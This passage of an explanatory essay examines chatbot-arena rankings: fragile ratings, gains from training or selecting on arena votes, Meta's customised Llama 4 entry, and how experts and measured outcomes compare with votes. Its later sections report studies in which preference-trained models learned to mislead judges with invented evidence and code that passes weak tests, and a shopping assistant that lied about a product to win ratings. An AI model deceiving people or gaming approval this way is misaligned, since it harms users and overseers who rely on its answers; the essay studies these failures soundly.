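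| Version | With style control | Without style control | Coding prompts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Chat | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| GPT-5, low effort | 14 | 18 | 8 |
| GPT-5, medium effort | 19 | 18 | 16 |
| GPT-5, high effort | 21 | 20 | 18 |

(The first two columns rank 22 models and the third ranks 18.)

Scale points out that benchmarks suggested the reverse order for the three levels of effort. In a post quoted by Willison (2025), Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, wrote that GPT-5 led the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis's ranking at high effort but fell below the older GPT-4.1 at minimal effort. On Showdown, with style control, GPT-4.1 ranked 8th, ahead of all three reasoning versions.

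To test whether people behave differently when a comparison interrupts an ordinary conversation, Scale asked annotators to write prompts specifically for testing models. The reasoning version still lost most of its decisive battles against 11 of 12 opponents, winning only 25% against Gemini 2.5 Flash. With 55 to 84 battles per opponent, the closer results could be due to chance, but the 25% win rate is too low to be.

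One likely reason is that most of Showdown's prompts are easy, so voters rarely need the ability that benchmarks of hard problems reward. According to Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), only 12.4% of prompts involved coding and 4.0% reasoning, and most needed no more than a high-school or undergraduate education. In comparisons between Claude models with and without extended thinking, thinking helped on the difficult prompts, but there were too few of those to affect the overall result.

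This may explain why extra reasoning gained GPT-5 so little, but not why the reasoning version did so much worse than GPT-5 Chat. Formatting may be part of the reason. Scale noticed that two other OpenAI reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, did not consistently format their answers when used through OpenAI's API and tended to rank lower. In a March 2026 version of Scale's table, asterisks mark three models: o3, o4-mini and GPT-5 at medium effort. Scale doesn't explain the asterisks beside the table or on its methodology page, but they probably flag the formatting problem, since o3 and o4-mini are two of the three models marked.

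The same table suggests that voters don't dislike reasoning itself. GPT-5 Chat ranked 8th and GPT-5 at medium effort 24th. The chat version of GPT-5.2 ranked 1st and the medium-effort version, which has no asterisk, 11th. But Claude Opus 4.5 ranked slightly higher with extended thinking (2nd) than without it (3rd). Something more specific to OpenAI's versions seems to contribute to the gaps, such as their tone, their formatting or the purpose OpenAI tuned them for. Scale acknowledges that OpenAI optimised the reasoning version of GPT-5 for developers, especially for coding and for agents that carry out tasks.

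Scale has a commercial interest in this result. It sells human feedback to AI developers, and its Showdown policy allows it to supply outside parties with data similar to the votes after a 60-day delay. A finding that benchmarks don't capture what users want is good advertising for such data. Independent confirmation would therefore be valuable, although Scale's interest isn't a reason to think the votes are false.

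The case also shows that two models can share a name, so a claim that GPT-5 leads both an arena and a benchmark may refer to two different models. Zilinskas and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping reasoning levels separate, which is partly why some of their samples are so small.

### Two votes out of 57,477

First place in an arena can depend on very few votes. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for small sets of votes whose removal would change the leader. Removing two votes from a public Arena dataset of 57,477 put GPT-4-0125-preview in first place instead of GPT-4-1106-preview, an earlier version of the same model.

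There are about 1.65 billion ways to choose two votes from that dataset, so the researchers couldn't recompute the ranking for each pair. Instead, they gave each vote a weight of 1 and estimated how the gap between two models' ratings would change if that weight fell to 0. They then removed the votes with the largest estimated effect and recalculated the ratings exactly. This confirms the changes they report, but the method can miss smaller sets of votes that would also change the ranking.

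The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* describes the two votes. In both, GPT-4-0125-preview lost to a far weaker model, ranked 43rd in one case and 45th in the other. Such upsets have a large effect because, in the Bradley-Terry model, a vote pulls on a rating in proportion to the difference between the result and the prediction. If a model has a 90% chance of winning, a win pulls its rating up by 0.1 units and a loss pulls it down by 0.9, so one loss cancels nine wins.

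The researchers chose the two most damaging votes they could find. Removing two votes at random would almost never change anything, and even these two mattered only because the leaders were nearly tied. Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, applied a related method to the same votes and needed to remove five votes or reverse three. They also tried a stricter test, in which the lower-ranked model had to overtake the higher one by enough to separate their confidence intervals. This took about 13 times as many changes on average across their datasets. Arena already deals with much of the problem by giving joint places to models with overlapping intervals, provided readers don't treat the first model listed as the sole winner.

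Rankings can be this fragile without careless voting, though it may cause some upsets. Huang and colleagues found that removing 17 of 109,892 games from historical NBA data, which involves no votes, changed the top team. MT-bench, a set of 80 carefully written questions with expert judges, was much sturdier, and it took 92 removals out of 3,355 to change its top model. The researchers credit the experts and questions, but a larger gap between the best models could also explain the difference, since they found that close scores are the easiest to overturn.

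Sampling error alone is reason to ignore small rating gaps in a dataset of this size. The 57,477 votes cover 64 models, and each vote compares two, so a model has about 1,800 votes on average. Against equally strong opponents and without ties, that many votes give a rating a standard error of about 8 points, so two such models would need to be more than 20 points apart for us to be confident of their order.

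Collecting more votes reduces this error, but a small gap still means that voters prefer one model only slightly more often than the other.

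## What happens to other measures when a model is trained or selected for arena wins?

In their audit of Arena, Singh and colleagues trained copies of one model on different amounts of arena data, which tests the effect of optimisation directly rather than through a correlation across models. Copies trained on more arena data did much better on arena-style prompts but scored about the same on an academic exam.

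### Training on arena data

The researchers fine-tuned three copies of a small base model with 7 billion parameters, which the AI company Cohere uses for its Command models. Each copy was trained on about 166,000 examples (1,300 steps of 128) with identical settings. Arena data made up none of the first copy's examples, 30% of the second's and 70% of the third's. The rest came from a proprietary collection covering instruction-following, mathematics, code and several languages.

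The test was ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult English prompts that Arena's team selected from visitors' requests. The researchers compared each copy's answers with those of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a Meta model of similar size, and had GPT-4o pick the better answer in each pair. They also tested the three copies on MMLU, the older and easier exam that MMLU-Pro is based on.

| Arena data in the mixture | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
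|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

With 500 prompts, the sampling error of a win rate is about 2 points, so chance can't explain the gain on ArenaHard. The researchers describe the rise from 23.5% to 49.9% as a relative gain of 112%. If human voters on Arena had produced these win rates, the third copy would have been rated about 200 points above the first.

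No humans voted in this experiment, however. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts judged by a language model, so it can't support a claim about gains on Arena. This objection is fair. Cohere's summary of the work states that training on Arena data can significantly improve a model's ranking, which the experiment did not measure. Singh and colleagues defend the test by noting ArenaHard's 98.6% correlation with Arena's human rankings. But that correlation is across existing models, and it need not hold for a model newly trained on the same kind of data.

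An automated judge might be easier than a person to impress with long, tidy answers. Findeis and colleagues compared the two on MultiPref, a dataset in which people and GPT-4 Turbo judged the same 10,000 conversations. On their scale, the link between being wordier and winning was 0.38 for GPT-4 Turbo and 0.30 to 0.37 for four sets of human judgements. For structured formatting, it was 0.29 for GPT-4 Turbo and 0.22 to 0.26 for people. If GPT-4o judges similarly, it probably exaggerated the gain somewhat, but a bias of this size is unlikely to account for most of it.

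MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so the 0.6-point gap between the first and third copies could be chance. The second copy's 2.1-point drop is too large to blame on the choice of questions, but the copy with the most arena data scored higher than the second, so scores don't fall steadily as the share of arena data rises. The researchers also trained only one copy per mixture, and another run on the same mixture might have scored differently.

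Singh and colleagues go further than their experiment supports when they conclude that the gains from arena data are highly specific and don't generalise. That conclusion implies the model overfitted, which they define as doing well on familiar inputs and worse on unfamiliar ones. The only measure they report outside the arena is MMLU, which mostly tests knowledge that a model picks up in pre-training. Fine-tuning usually adds little to that knowledge. The third copy might have become much better at explaining a concept or planning a project without gaining a point on MMLU. It might also have become worse at mathematics or at writing in other languages, because arena data replaced examples that taught those skills. MMLU isn't well suited to detecting either change.

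The gain on ArenaHard could partly reflect greater usefulness. Arena's team chose the prompts for qualities such as complexity, domain knowledge and the need for problem-solving, so a model that handles them better may well be a better assistant for people with similar requests.

The model may have already seen some of the questions, but that would explain only part of the improvement in the table. Arena's visitors often repeat one another's prompts, so a developer who holds last month's prompts has some of next month's. In 197,217 single-turn conversations from November 2024 to April 2025, Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of December's prompts reappeared word for word in January, and about 9% reappeared in the same or nearly the same form. If 9% of ArenaHard's prompts had been in the training data and the model had won on every one of them, its win rate would have risen by about 7 points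 rather than 26. Most of the improvement must have come from something broader, such as practice with the kinds of request that visitors make or a style of answer that the judge rates highly.

A fuller experiment would give the same three copies to human judges, with prompts from people who have never used an arena, and would test the skills that the arena data displaced. It would also need a larger model. This experiment used only supervised fine-tuning, so it does not show what happens when a developer trains on the votes themselves.

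### When preference training carries over

Older experiments with paid judges suggest that training on human preferences can improve other measures too. In *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022), Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained versions of GPT-3 on contractors' example answers and on their rankings of the models' answers. The contractors preferred the resulting model, InstructGPT, to GPT-3 by a wide margin. On tasks that required sticking to a supplied text, InstructGPT made things up about half as often as GPT-3 (21% of the time against 41%). It scored lower than GPT-3 on some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation, but OpenAI greatly reduced those losses by mixing pre-training text into the reinforcement learning.

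Bai and colleagues at Anthropic found in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) that small models did worse on a wide range of benchmarks after preference training, while models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did as well as before or better. A flat MMLU score in one model with 7 billion parameters is therefore a poor guide to the effect on a large one.

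These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that preference training only ever teaches a model to please. But both laboratories used paid workers rather than anonymous visitors, and both started from models that were poor assistants by today's standards. A model that barely follows instructions can learn a lot from almost any sensible feedback. Neither experiment could test whether a strong model still learns something useful from arena votes.

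### Selecting among private variants

A developer can also gain rating points by testing several variants and releasing the one that scores best, without training on arena data. Singh and colleagues collected anonymous battles from January to March 2025 and asked the unnamed models who had made them. This method relies on the models answering correctly, but it suggests that Meta was testing 27 private variants in the weeks before it released Llama 4, and that Google was testing 10. Meta had another 16 on Arena's separate ranking for models that handle images.

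Suppose that all 27 variants are equally good and that each measured rating has a standard error of 10 points. By the researchers' formula, in which the standard error is about 347/√n after n votes, this corresponds to roughly 1,200 votes per variant. If the errors follow a bell curve, the highest of N measured ratings exceeds the true rating by an average of

σ × N ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)^(N−1) dx

where σ is the standard error, φ is the standard bell curve and Φ(x) is the share of that curve lying below x. For N = 27, the part after σ comes to about 2.0, so the best score is about 20 points too high. A 20-point lead corresponds to winning about 53% of decisive votes, which is a small advantage but can be worth several places where ratings are close.

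(Singh and colleagues use the simpler expression σ√(2 ln N), which gives 26 points here. It is an upper limit on the average and overshoots noticeably for numbers like these.)

Doubling the number of equal variants from 27 to 54 raises the average excess only from 20 points to about 23. The number of votes matters more, because collecting four times as many halves the standard error and therefore the excess.

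The arithmetic changes if the variants really differ. Let their true ratings have a standard deviation of s, and let the measurement error be e. The measured ratings then have a standard deviation of √(s² + e²), and the winner's expected lead over the average variant splits into two parts:

real advantage = 2.0 × s² / √(s² + e²)

luck = 2.0 × e² / √(s² + e²)

With s = 20 and e = 10, the winner's measured lead is about 45 points, of which 36 are real and 9 are luck. The developer gains more than it would if the variants were equally good, and less of the gain is error that later votes will correct.

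LMArena relies on this point in its reply, arguing that luck soon disappears as new votes arrive, that any sizeable boost must come from a better model, and that a good benchmark should help providers find their best model. The first claim is right if new votes come to outnumber the old ones. The other two depend on what "better" means. The 36 points reflect a real preference among voters, but if true quality varied by only 5 points among the variants, as in the toy calculation at the start, about 2 of the 36 would come from quality.

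Singh and colleagues count the lasting part as bias too. That seems statistically wrong, because a rating that correctly predicts votes isn't biased. Their underlying complaint is more convincing: a company that gets 27 attempts can outrank one that has a stronger set of models but gets only one attempt.

The two sides also disagree about the size of the effect, though by less than it first appears. The researchers simulated selecting among variants and found a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one case and about 50 points from 20 in another. Those figures imply that the measured ratings had standard deviations of about 65 and 27 points respectively. LMArena objects that the researchers chose the spread arbitrarily, and the simulation can't show how much any company's variants differ. LMArena estimates that luck alone adds about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The researchers'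 formula gives 17.7 for 50 identical variants with that many votes, and the exact average is about 14. The disagreement is therefore mainly about how much the variants differ, which providers don't publish.

Singh and colleagues also tried selection on the real Arena. They submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model, without telling Arena that they were the same. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them. As LMArena points out, the confidence intervals overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. A provider that is allowed to keep the higher score still benefits from it.

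Their other pair is more relevant to how selection affects quality. Two versions of Aya-Vision-32B both reached Cohere's final round of candidates, and each was slightly better on a different subset of benchmarks. They scored 1097 and 1059 on Arena, with nine models in between. If that gap is real, a developer could gain almost 40 points by choosing between two versions with similar benchmark results. However, the intervals overlap slightly here too, and one pair is limited evidence.

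### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick on 5 April 2025 as an open-weight model, which anyone could download and run. In the announcement, reproduced in Willison's *llama 4*, Meta reported an Arena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version", enough for second place. The downloadable model was different, and Arena had not yet ranked it. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), Arena planned to test the standard version and publish its results shortly afterwards.

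Meta had labelled the entry "experimental". heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the label was correct and that Arena's rules didn't specifically forbid customised versions, but that readers weren't told the result didn't apply to the freely available model. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta had not interpreted Arena's policy in the way it expected providers to. Arena promised to update its rules and released more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles. A Meta spokesperson quoted in The Verge Today's *Meta llama 4 maverick benchmarks gaming* replied that "we experiment with all types of custom variants" and described the entry as a chat-optimised version that also did well on Arena.

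Findeis and colleagues used the published battles to measure how the two versions differed. They gave the released model the same prompts and compared its answers with the experimental version's, using their trait labels. A positive strength means the experimental version showed more of the trait.

| Trait | Experimental version against released version |
|---|---|
| More verbose | 0.97 |
| More bold and italics | 0.96 |
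| More enthusiastic tone | 0.95 |
| Compliments the user's question or prompt | 0.92 |
| Friendlier tone | 0.92 |
| Admits limits or uncertainty more | −0.03 |
| Follows the requested format more strictly | −0.14 |
| More formal language | −0.37 |
| More concise | −0.75 |

These differences are close to the maximum possible. A strength of 0.92 means that the experimental version was more complimentary in at least 92% of the pairs. By comparison, Gemini 2.5 Pro, also a wordy model, scored 0.74 for verbosity against GPT-4o. Voters' preference for long, heavily formatted answers would have helped the experimental version, which lost places when Arena's team adjusted for style and tone.

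Of the traits in the table, weaker adherence to the requested format is the clearest sign of a drawback, because an answer that ignores a request for one line or a particular layout is worse by almost any standard. The effect is modest and depends on an automated labeller, but its 95% interval runs from −0.16 to −0.11, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

Beyond that, this well-known case is limited evidence about quality. The released model was decent for its time. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* gives it 132 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which ranked it 15th of 101 models at release. We can't tell whether the customisation raised or lowered capability, because that would require running the same benchmarks on the experimental version, which is no longer accessible. It is also unclear how much of that version's success came from selection, because Singh and colleagues could count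 Meta's private variants but couldn't see their scores.

Other developers have since moved away from this style. Measured against GPT-4o on 500 English prompts, OpenAI's GPT-5 Chat scored 0.69 for bold and italics and 0.23 for verbosity, while its successor, GPT-5.1 Chat, scored −0.50 and −0.85. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.55 for complimenting the user's question, and Gemini 3 Pro scored −0.03. Either these companies decided that the extra votes didn't justify the style, or they found other ways to win votes.

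### Arena's reply and its rule changes

Arena and its critics both had something at stake. Eight of the paper's 13 authors worked at Cohere, whose models compete in the ranking, and Arena's standing depends on people trusting it. LMArena's reply covers the disputes over ArenaHard and the effect of selection, as well as how Arena treats different providers.

Singh and colleagues described private testing as an unstated policy that favoured a few large companies. LMArena answers that it published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024, that any provider may submit as many variants as it has room for, and that it has only ever published results for publicly available models. The last point confirms that a provider can test many variants while the public sees results only for those it releases. It is less clear whether every provider knew this. The researchers found no academic laboratory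 testing privately, and they say they learned of the practice only after contacting LMArena in November 2024. LMArena's promise to state explicitly that everyone may test multiple variants suggests that the older policy did not make this clear.

LMArena also says that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. But Singh and colleagues say Cohere had never tested privately before it submitted variants for their study, which weakens this rebuttal.

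LMArena also objected that the paper put open models' share of Arena's data at only 8.8%. It said the true figure was 40.9% and that the researchers had left out open-weight models such as Llama. The paper's later version gives 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for open-weight ones. These add up to 38.6%, so little of the numerical dispute remains.

The data is still concentrated among the top companies. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of it and Google 19.2%. LMArena says it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience. This policy is reasonable, but it also gives the leading companies more training data. Private testing also increases the data a company can collect. When Cohere went from one variant on Arena to three, the share of prompts it could collect rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

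LMArena announced that it would state explicitly that providers may test multiple variants, mark retired models as retired, and label a model's score "provisional" if its provider had tested more than 10 models in parallel. The label would stay until 2,000 new votes had arrived after the release. Arena's current rules include a preliminary label of this kind.

The protection the planned label would give depends on whether votes from the test period still count. After 2,000 votes the standard error is about 8 points, so the best of 27 equally good variants would start about 16 points too high. If Arena pooled those votes with 2,000 new ones, the excess would fall to about 8 points, and reducing it to 2 would take about 14,000 new votes. If Arena discarded the votes the provider used to choose the variant, the excess would disappear at once, but the rating would be less precise until more votes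 came in.

Singh and colleagues had also asked Arena to publish the score of every variant a provider submits and to limit each provider to about three variants at a time. LMArena announced neither change, and private testing continues. Publishing every score would let outsiders correct for luck and see how much a company's variants differ in their appeal to voters. To find out whether the winning variant was also the most capable, they would need benchmark scores for it and the variants it beat.

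## Do experts and measured results agree with the votes?

Experts mostly prefer the same kinds of answer as other people, though they seem less impressed by length and by citations that don't support the text. Votes are a less reliable guide to what people achieve with an answer, especially when voters can't check it before choosing.

### Experts and lay judges on the same answers

MultiPref, the dataset Findeis and colleagues used to compare people with GPT-4 Turbo, can also be used to compare experts with non-experts. Two experts and two non-experts judged each conversation, and the table gives the strength of their preference for each trait.

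| Trait | Experts (two sets) | Non-experts (two sets) |
|---|---|---|
| More verbose | 0.30, 0.32 | 0.37, 0.37 |
| More structured formatting | 0.22, 0.23 | 0.25, 0.26 |
| More bold and italics | 0.16, 0.15 | 0.16, 0.17 |
| More formal language | 0.10, 0.11 | 0.12, 0.13 |
| More concise | −0.26, −0.27 | −0.31, −0.32 |

Experts and non-experts have the same tastes, but the experts' are slightly weaker. The 0.06 difference in verbosity means the wordier answer won about three more votes in every hundred among non-experts than among experts. The judges, including GPT-4 Turbo, differed most on these five traits, so experts and non-experts were no more than about 0.06 apart on any other trait.

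That includes factual correctness, which one might expect experts to reward much more. But the automated correctness labels were so unreliable that they could have hidden a real gap. The data are therefore good evidence that experts share the public's taste in style, but weak evidence on whether experts are better at spotting mistakes.

Chiang and colleagues on Arena's team tested this more directly in a 2024 paper. They showed experts a sample of battles without the models' names and asked them to check the facts with a search engine. The experts agreed with the original voters 72% to 83% of the time and with each other 79% to 90% of the time. Much of the disagreement between voters and experts was therefore the kind that experts also have with each other. But models have improved a lot since then, and their remaining errors are probably harder for a casual reader to notice.

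Surge AI, in a much harsher review, disagreed with 52% of the 500 Arena votes it examined. In one, the voter chose an answer claiming that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. The round pan has an area of about 64 square inches, and the rectangular one has 117. In another, the winning answer put a line from *The Wizard of Oz* in the wrong scene.

Voters can miss plain errors, but the 52% is hard to use as an error rate. Surge doesn't explain how it chose the votes, who reviewed them, whether the reviewers knew the outcome or how it counted ties. Ties matter because two careful judges can easily differ over whether one answer is slightly better or both are equally good. If the figure covered only votes that picked a winner, voters agreed with Surge no more often than a coin toss would, which is hard to reconcile with the correlations of about 0.7 between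 arena ranks and the broadest benchmarks. Surge also sells human-labelled data to AI developers, so it stands to gain if they stop trusting votes from unpaid visitors.

### Arenas for specialists

Arena's own expert category selects difficult prompts rather than qualified voters, so it can't show what experts prefer. Two other arenas have recruited specialists.

*SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an arena for questions about scientific literature. When a researcher asks a question, the software searches for relevant papers and gives the same 30 extracts to two models. Each model writes an answer with citations, and the software removes headings, bold text and other formatting before the researcher votes. The first voters were 102 researchers who had each published at least two peer-reviewed papers and received an hour of training. The site later opened to other scientists,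 and by January 2026 the project had 20,832 votes.

These votes seem fairly dependable. In a sample of 400 comparisons, a second expert from a similar field agreed with the first 82% of the time. When experts judged the same answers again at least two weeks later, they gave the same judgement 94% of the time. The researchers also reviewed 133 votes from the wider community and considered 9% of them wrong, although they were checking their own project.

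The best evidence from SciArena that expertise matters is about citations. Zhao and colleagues compared SciArena's style coefficients with those from Search Arena, a similar project for search-assisted models that is open to the public.

| Feature | SciArena | Search Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.141 | 0.33 |
| Number of citations | 0.039 | 0.209 |
| Citations that support the answer | 0.155 | 0.29 |
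| Citations that don't support it | −0.154 | 0.27 |

Search Arena's voters rewarded irrelevant citations almost as much as relevant ones, while SciArena's researchers penalised them. Someone who knows a field will often recognise a cited paper and realise that it doesn't support the claim. The comparison isn't perfect, because the two sites answer different kinds of question and a language model classified SciArena's citations. But these problems would more easily explain a difference in the size of the effect than a reversal in its direction.

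SciArena's order also differs from that of SEAL Showdown, Scale AI's general arena. SEAL Showdown ranked GPT-4.1 above all three reasoning versions of GPT-5. In SciArena, GPT-5 leads GPT-4.1 by 104 points and should win about 65% of decisive votes between them. OpenAI's o3 came first of the 38 models in SciArena, followed by Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5, but two of these three have only a few hundred votes, too few to separate such close ratings.

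The voters' expertise may not be the main reason for this reversal. SciArena sets harder tasks than Showdown and removes all formatting, so Showdown's easy prompts and the inconsistent formatting of some OpenAI models may also have contributed. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b lost 48 places when Zilinskas and colleagues adjusted the French ranking for style, but it still came 11th in SciArena without any markup. Its position in the raw French ranking may therefore partly reflect real ability.

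In medicine, the experts' ranking looks less distinctive. *MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,571 votes from 357 clinicians between March and November 2025. The site verifies American clinicians through their professional registration or their account with Doximity, a network for doctors. Users put their own medical questions to two anonymous models, as on Arena.

In the published table, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking leads with 1128 points, followed by GPT-4o with 1103. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 has 981, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet is ninth of ten with 865. The paper's text instead gives the leader 1110 points and puts Gemini 2.5 Pro second, although the table omits that model. General voters had not favoured Claude 3.5 Sonnet either, preferring the small GPT-4o-mini in 2024. Like general voters, clinicians favoured answers with bold text, but answers with more lists tended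 to lose. Controlling for style hardly changed the ranking, and the ratings with and without that control had a correlation of 0.96.

Clinicians gave a reason for 153 of their votes. About a third of the reasons concerned depth and detail, and only about a fifth concerned accuracy. Clinicians may still care at least as much about accuracy as about detail, because when both answers seem correct, they have to choose for another reason.

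The speed of the clinicians' votes is less reassuring. Half the votes took 55 seconds or less, and the average was 2.5 minutes. The median length was 4,386 characters for preferred answers and 3,804 for the others, so a typical pair contains perhaps 1,300 words and takes about five minutes to read. Clinicians know what to look for and can skip the rest, but most probably didn't read both answers in full. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that voters may therefore favour persuasive but wrong answers. MedArena shows clinicians' quick preferences, which may be quite different from what they would conclude after checking the answers.

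### What people liked and what they achieved

An expert's preference is still an opinion about an answer. A few studies have instead measured how well people did with a model's help and compared this with how much they seemed to like it.

*The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar and colleagues, 2024) had 243 programmers work on coding tasks with help from seven models of varying ability. Models with better benchmark scores made programmers more productive, though not in proportion to the difference in scores. The programmers' preferences, such as how readily they accepted a model's suggestions, didn't correlate with their performance. In this study, at least, benchmarks predicted results better than users' reactions did.

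Even experienced people can misjudge how much an assistant has helped them. In a 2025 trial by the research organisation METR, 16 software developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. They took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards estimated that it had made them about 20% faster. Coding assistants have improved considerably since then, so the slowdown may well have disappeared. The developers' mistake is more relevant here, because they were judging their own finished work in their own field.

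Arena voters have an easier job in one respect, because they compare two answers side by side, while the developers had to estimate how long a task would have taken without help. Neither study used arena votes, so we can't tell from them how often the winning answer would also have led to the better result. To find out, an arena could randomly give people either the winning or the losing answer to a practical question and measure how well they did.

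### Approval without accuracy

If voters often can't tell whether an answer is correct, training on their judgements may make a model better at seeming correct. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on two tasks with known answers.

In the reading task, a model answered a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens (very roughly 3,700 words) by choosing between two possible answers and arguing for its choice. The researchers hired 35 people with experience of reading and question-answering, who had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, a model wrote Python programs, and ten students had ten minutes to judge whether each one worked. They could run the code and write their own tests. In both tasks, people earned more money for correct judgements.

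The researchers began with 7-billion-parameter models that already imitated good examples, and trained them further with reinforcement learning. For reading, they tried two reward models, one trained on Chatbot Arena votes and the other on people's judgements of similar arguments. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model for code. Instead, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, because students in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

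| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Judges' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

(The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.)

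The judges approved more answers after each round of training, although the models were hardly more accurate. In the second row, the judges were wrong more than half the time.

Wen and colleagues read the answers to find out why. The original reading model's answers sometimes supported one option and then the other, which revealed its mistakes. After training, its answers were consistent and included more plausible invented evidence. The trained programming model produced more tangled code with fewer helper functions. The students found this code hard to follow and relied on testing instead, but some faulty programs passed all their tests. Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the extra errors, since the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's (558 seconds against 540).

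The researchers also trained models directly on correctness. Those models became more accurate and misled judges far less often when they were wrong. This suggests that the flawed rewards caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

However, the training itself may have been flawed. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and report major bugs in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, presented in 2026. They argue that the bugs made the training unrealistic and unusually easy for a model to exploit, and may account for a significant portion of the findings. When they fixed the bugs in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claim. They add on ICLR Blogposts that they don't dispute the general idea that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead people.

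This criticism weakens the study's findings about training more than its findings about human judges. People did approve those wrong answers, so we can still conclude that a persuasive argument or a few passing tests can fool a motivated judge who is short of time. But we can no longer be confident that ordinary preference training would produce such answers. We shouldn't use the figures in the table to predict what happens when a developer optimises a model for arena votes, even though one of the rewards came from those votes. The corrected experiment was only one of several, so its failure to reproduce the effect doesn't show that the effect never occurs.

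The judges in the reading task also had only three minutes, which is too short to read 3,700 words, so they had to rely partly on the model's own argument. Answers to many arena prompts are easier to check. Someone who asks for a shorter version of her own email can see at once whether a model has kept her meaning. The worrying cases are long documents, unfamiliar subjects and code that the voter doesn't run.

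### Feedback after the outcome is known

Collecting ratings later can also make them more accurate. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *RLHS* that a person who rates advice immediately has to predict how things will turn out. If a shopping assistant falsely tells a customer that a television has 8K resolution, she will expect to be happy with it and will rate the assistant highly.

Let U be the benefit that the customer eventually gets. In simplified form, her immediate rating reflects

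E[U | what she believes after the conversation]

while a developer who wants to help her should care about

E[U | what is actually true].

Here E means the average over the possible outcomes. The assistant can raise the first quantity by changing what she believes, even if this lowers the second.

The researchers' method, hindsight simulation, gives the judge the outcome before asking for a verdict. In the shopping version, it works as follows:

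1. A language model plays a customer who has a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and must choose among three products. The assistant can see their features, but the customer has to ask.
2. After the conversation, the customer buys one product or none.
3. A language model simulates what happens next, for example the customer discovering that the television isn't 8K after all.
4. A simulated judge compares two such interactions, knowing how they turned out, and picks the better one.
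5. The researchers train the assistant on 10,000 of these choices, using either reinforcement learning or direct preference optimisation.

The simulated outcome depends on the product's real features, not on the assistant's claims. Lying may still persuade the customer to buy, but it no longer earns a good verdict when the product disappoints her. For comparison, the researchers trained other assistants on verdicts given before the outcome.

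They scored each purchase for utility. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying something that doesn't meet the requirement scores −1. A suitable product scores the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so a customer who pays $500 when a $400 television would have done gets 0.8. If no product is suitable, the best an assistant can do is say so, which leaves the customer at 0 instead of −1.

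During training on immediate verdicts, simulated satisfaction rose while utility fell below zero. The researchers then tested two finished assistants on 200 people recruited online, with half using each. Participants chose among set questions, decided whether to buy and rated the assistant. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers could return the product.

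| Measure | Trained on immediate verdicts | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings are practically the same, so a company that looked only at those would have no reason to choose the second assistant, even though it served customers far better. For the assistant trained on immediate feedback, Liang and colleagues found no significant correlation between participants' first ratings and the utility they ended up with.

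Comparing two answers, as arena voters do, doesn't fully protect against this. The simulated judges also chose between two interactions, and training on their immediate choices still led the assistant to make false claims. A real voter might do better if the two models contradict each other, because she would know that one of them is wrong, though she would still have to find out which.

The training feedback in this experiment came from a language model, not people, so the experiment doesn't show that human votes would have made the assistant equally dishonest. The setting also rewarded lying unusually well, because the customer couldn't look at the product's features herself. Hindsight is also easier to simulate for shopping than for career advice, where the outcome may take years and depend on many other things. Still, the benefit of training with hindsight seems to have spread beyond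 shopping. On a set of tests for made-up facts, where higher is better, the original model averaged 0.44, the version trained on immediate verdicts 0.43 and the one trained with hindsight 0.50.

An arena could try a simple version without simulation by asking some voters a day later whether the recipe worked or the program ran, and whether they would still vote the same way. Many wouldn't reply, and those who did might not be typical of voters. But even a modest sample would give some idea of how often voters regret their choice, and for which kinds of prompt.

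### Why lay votes are still useful

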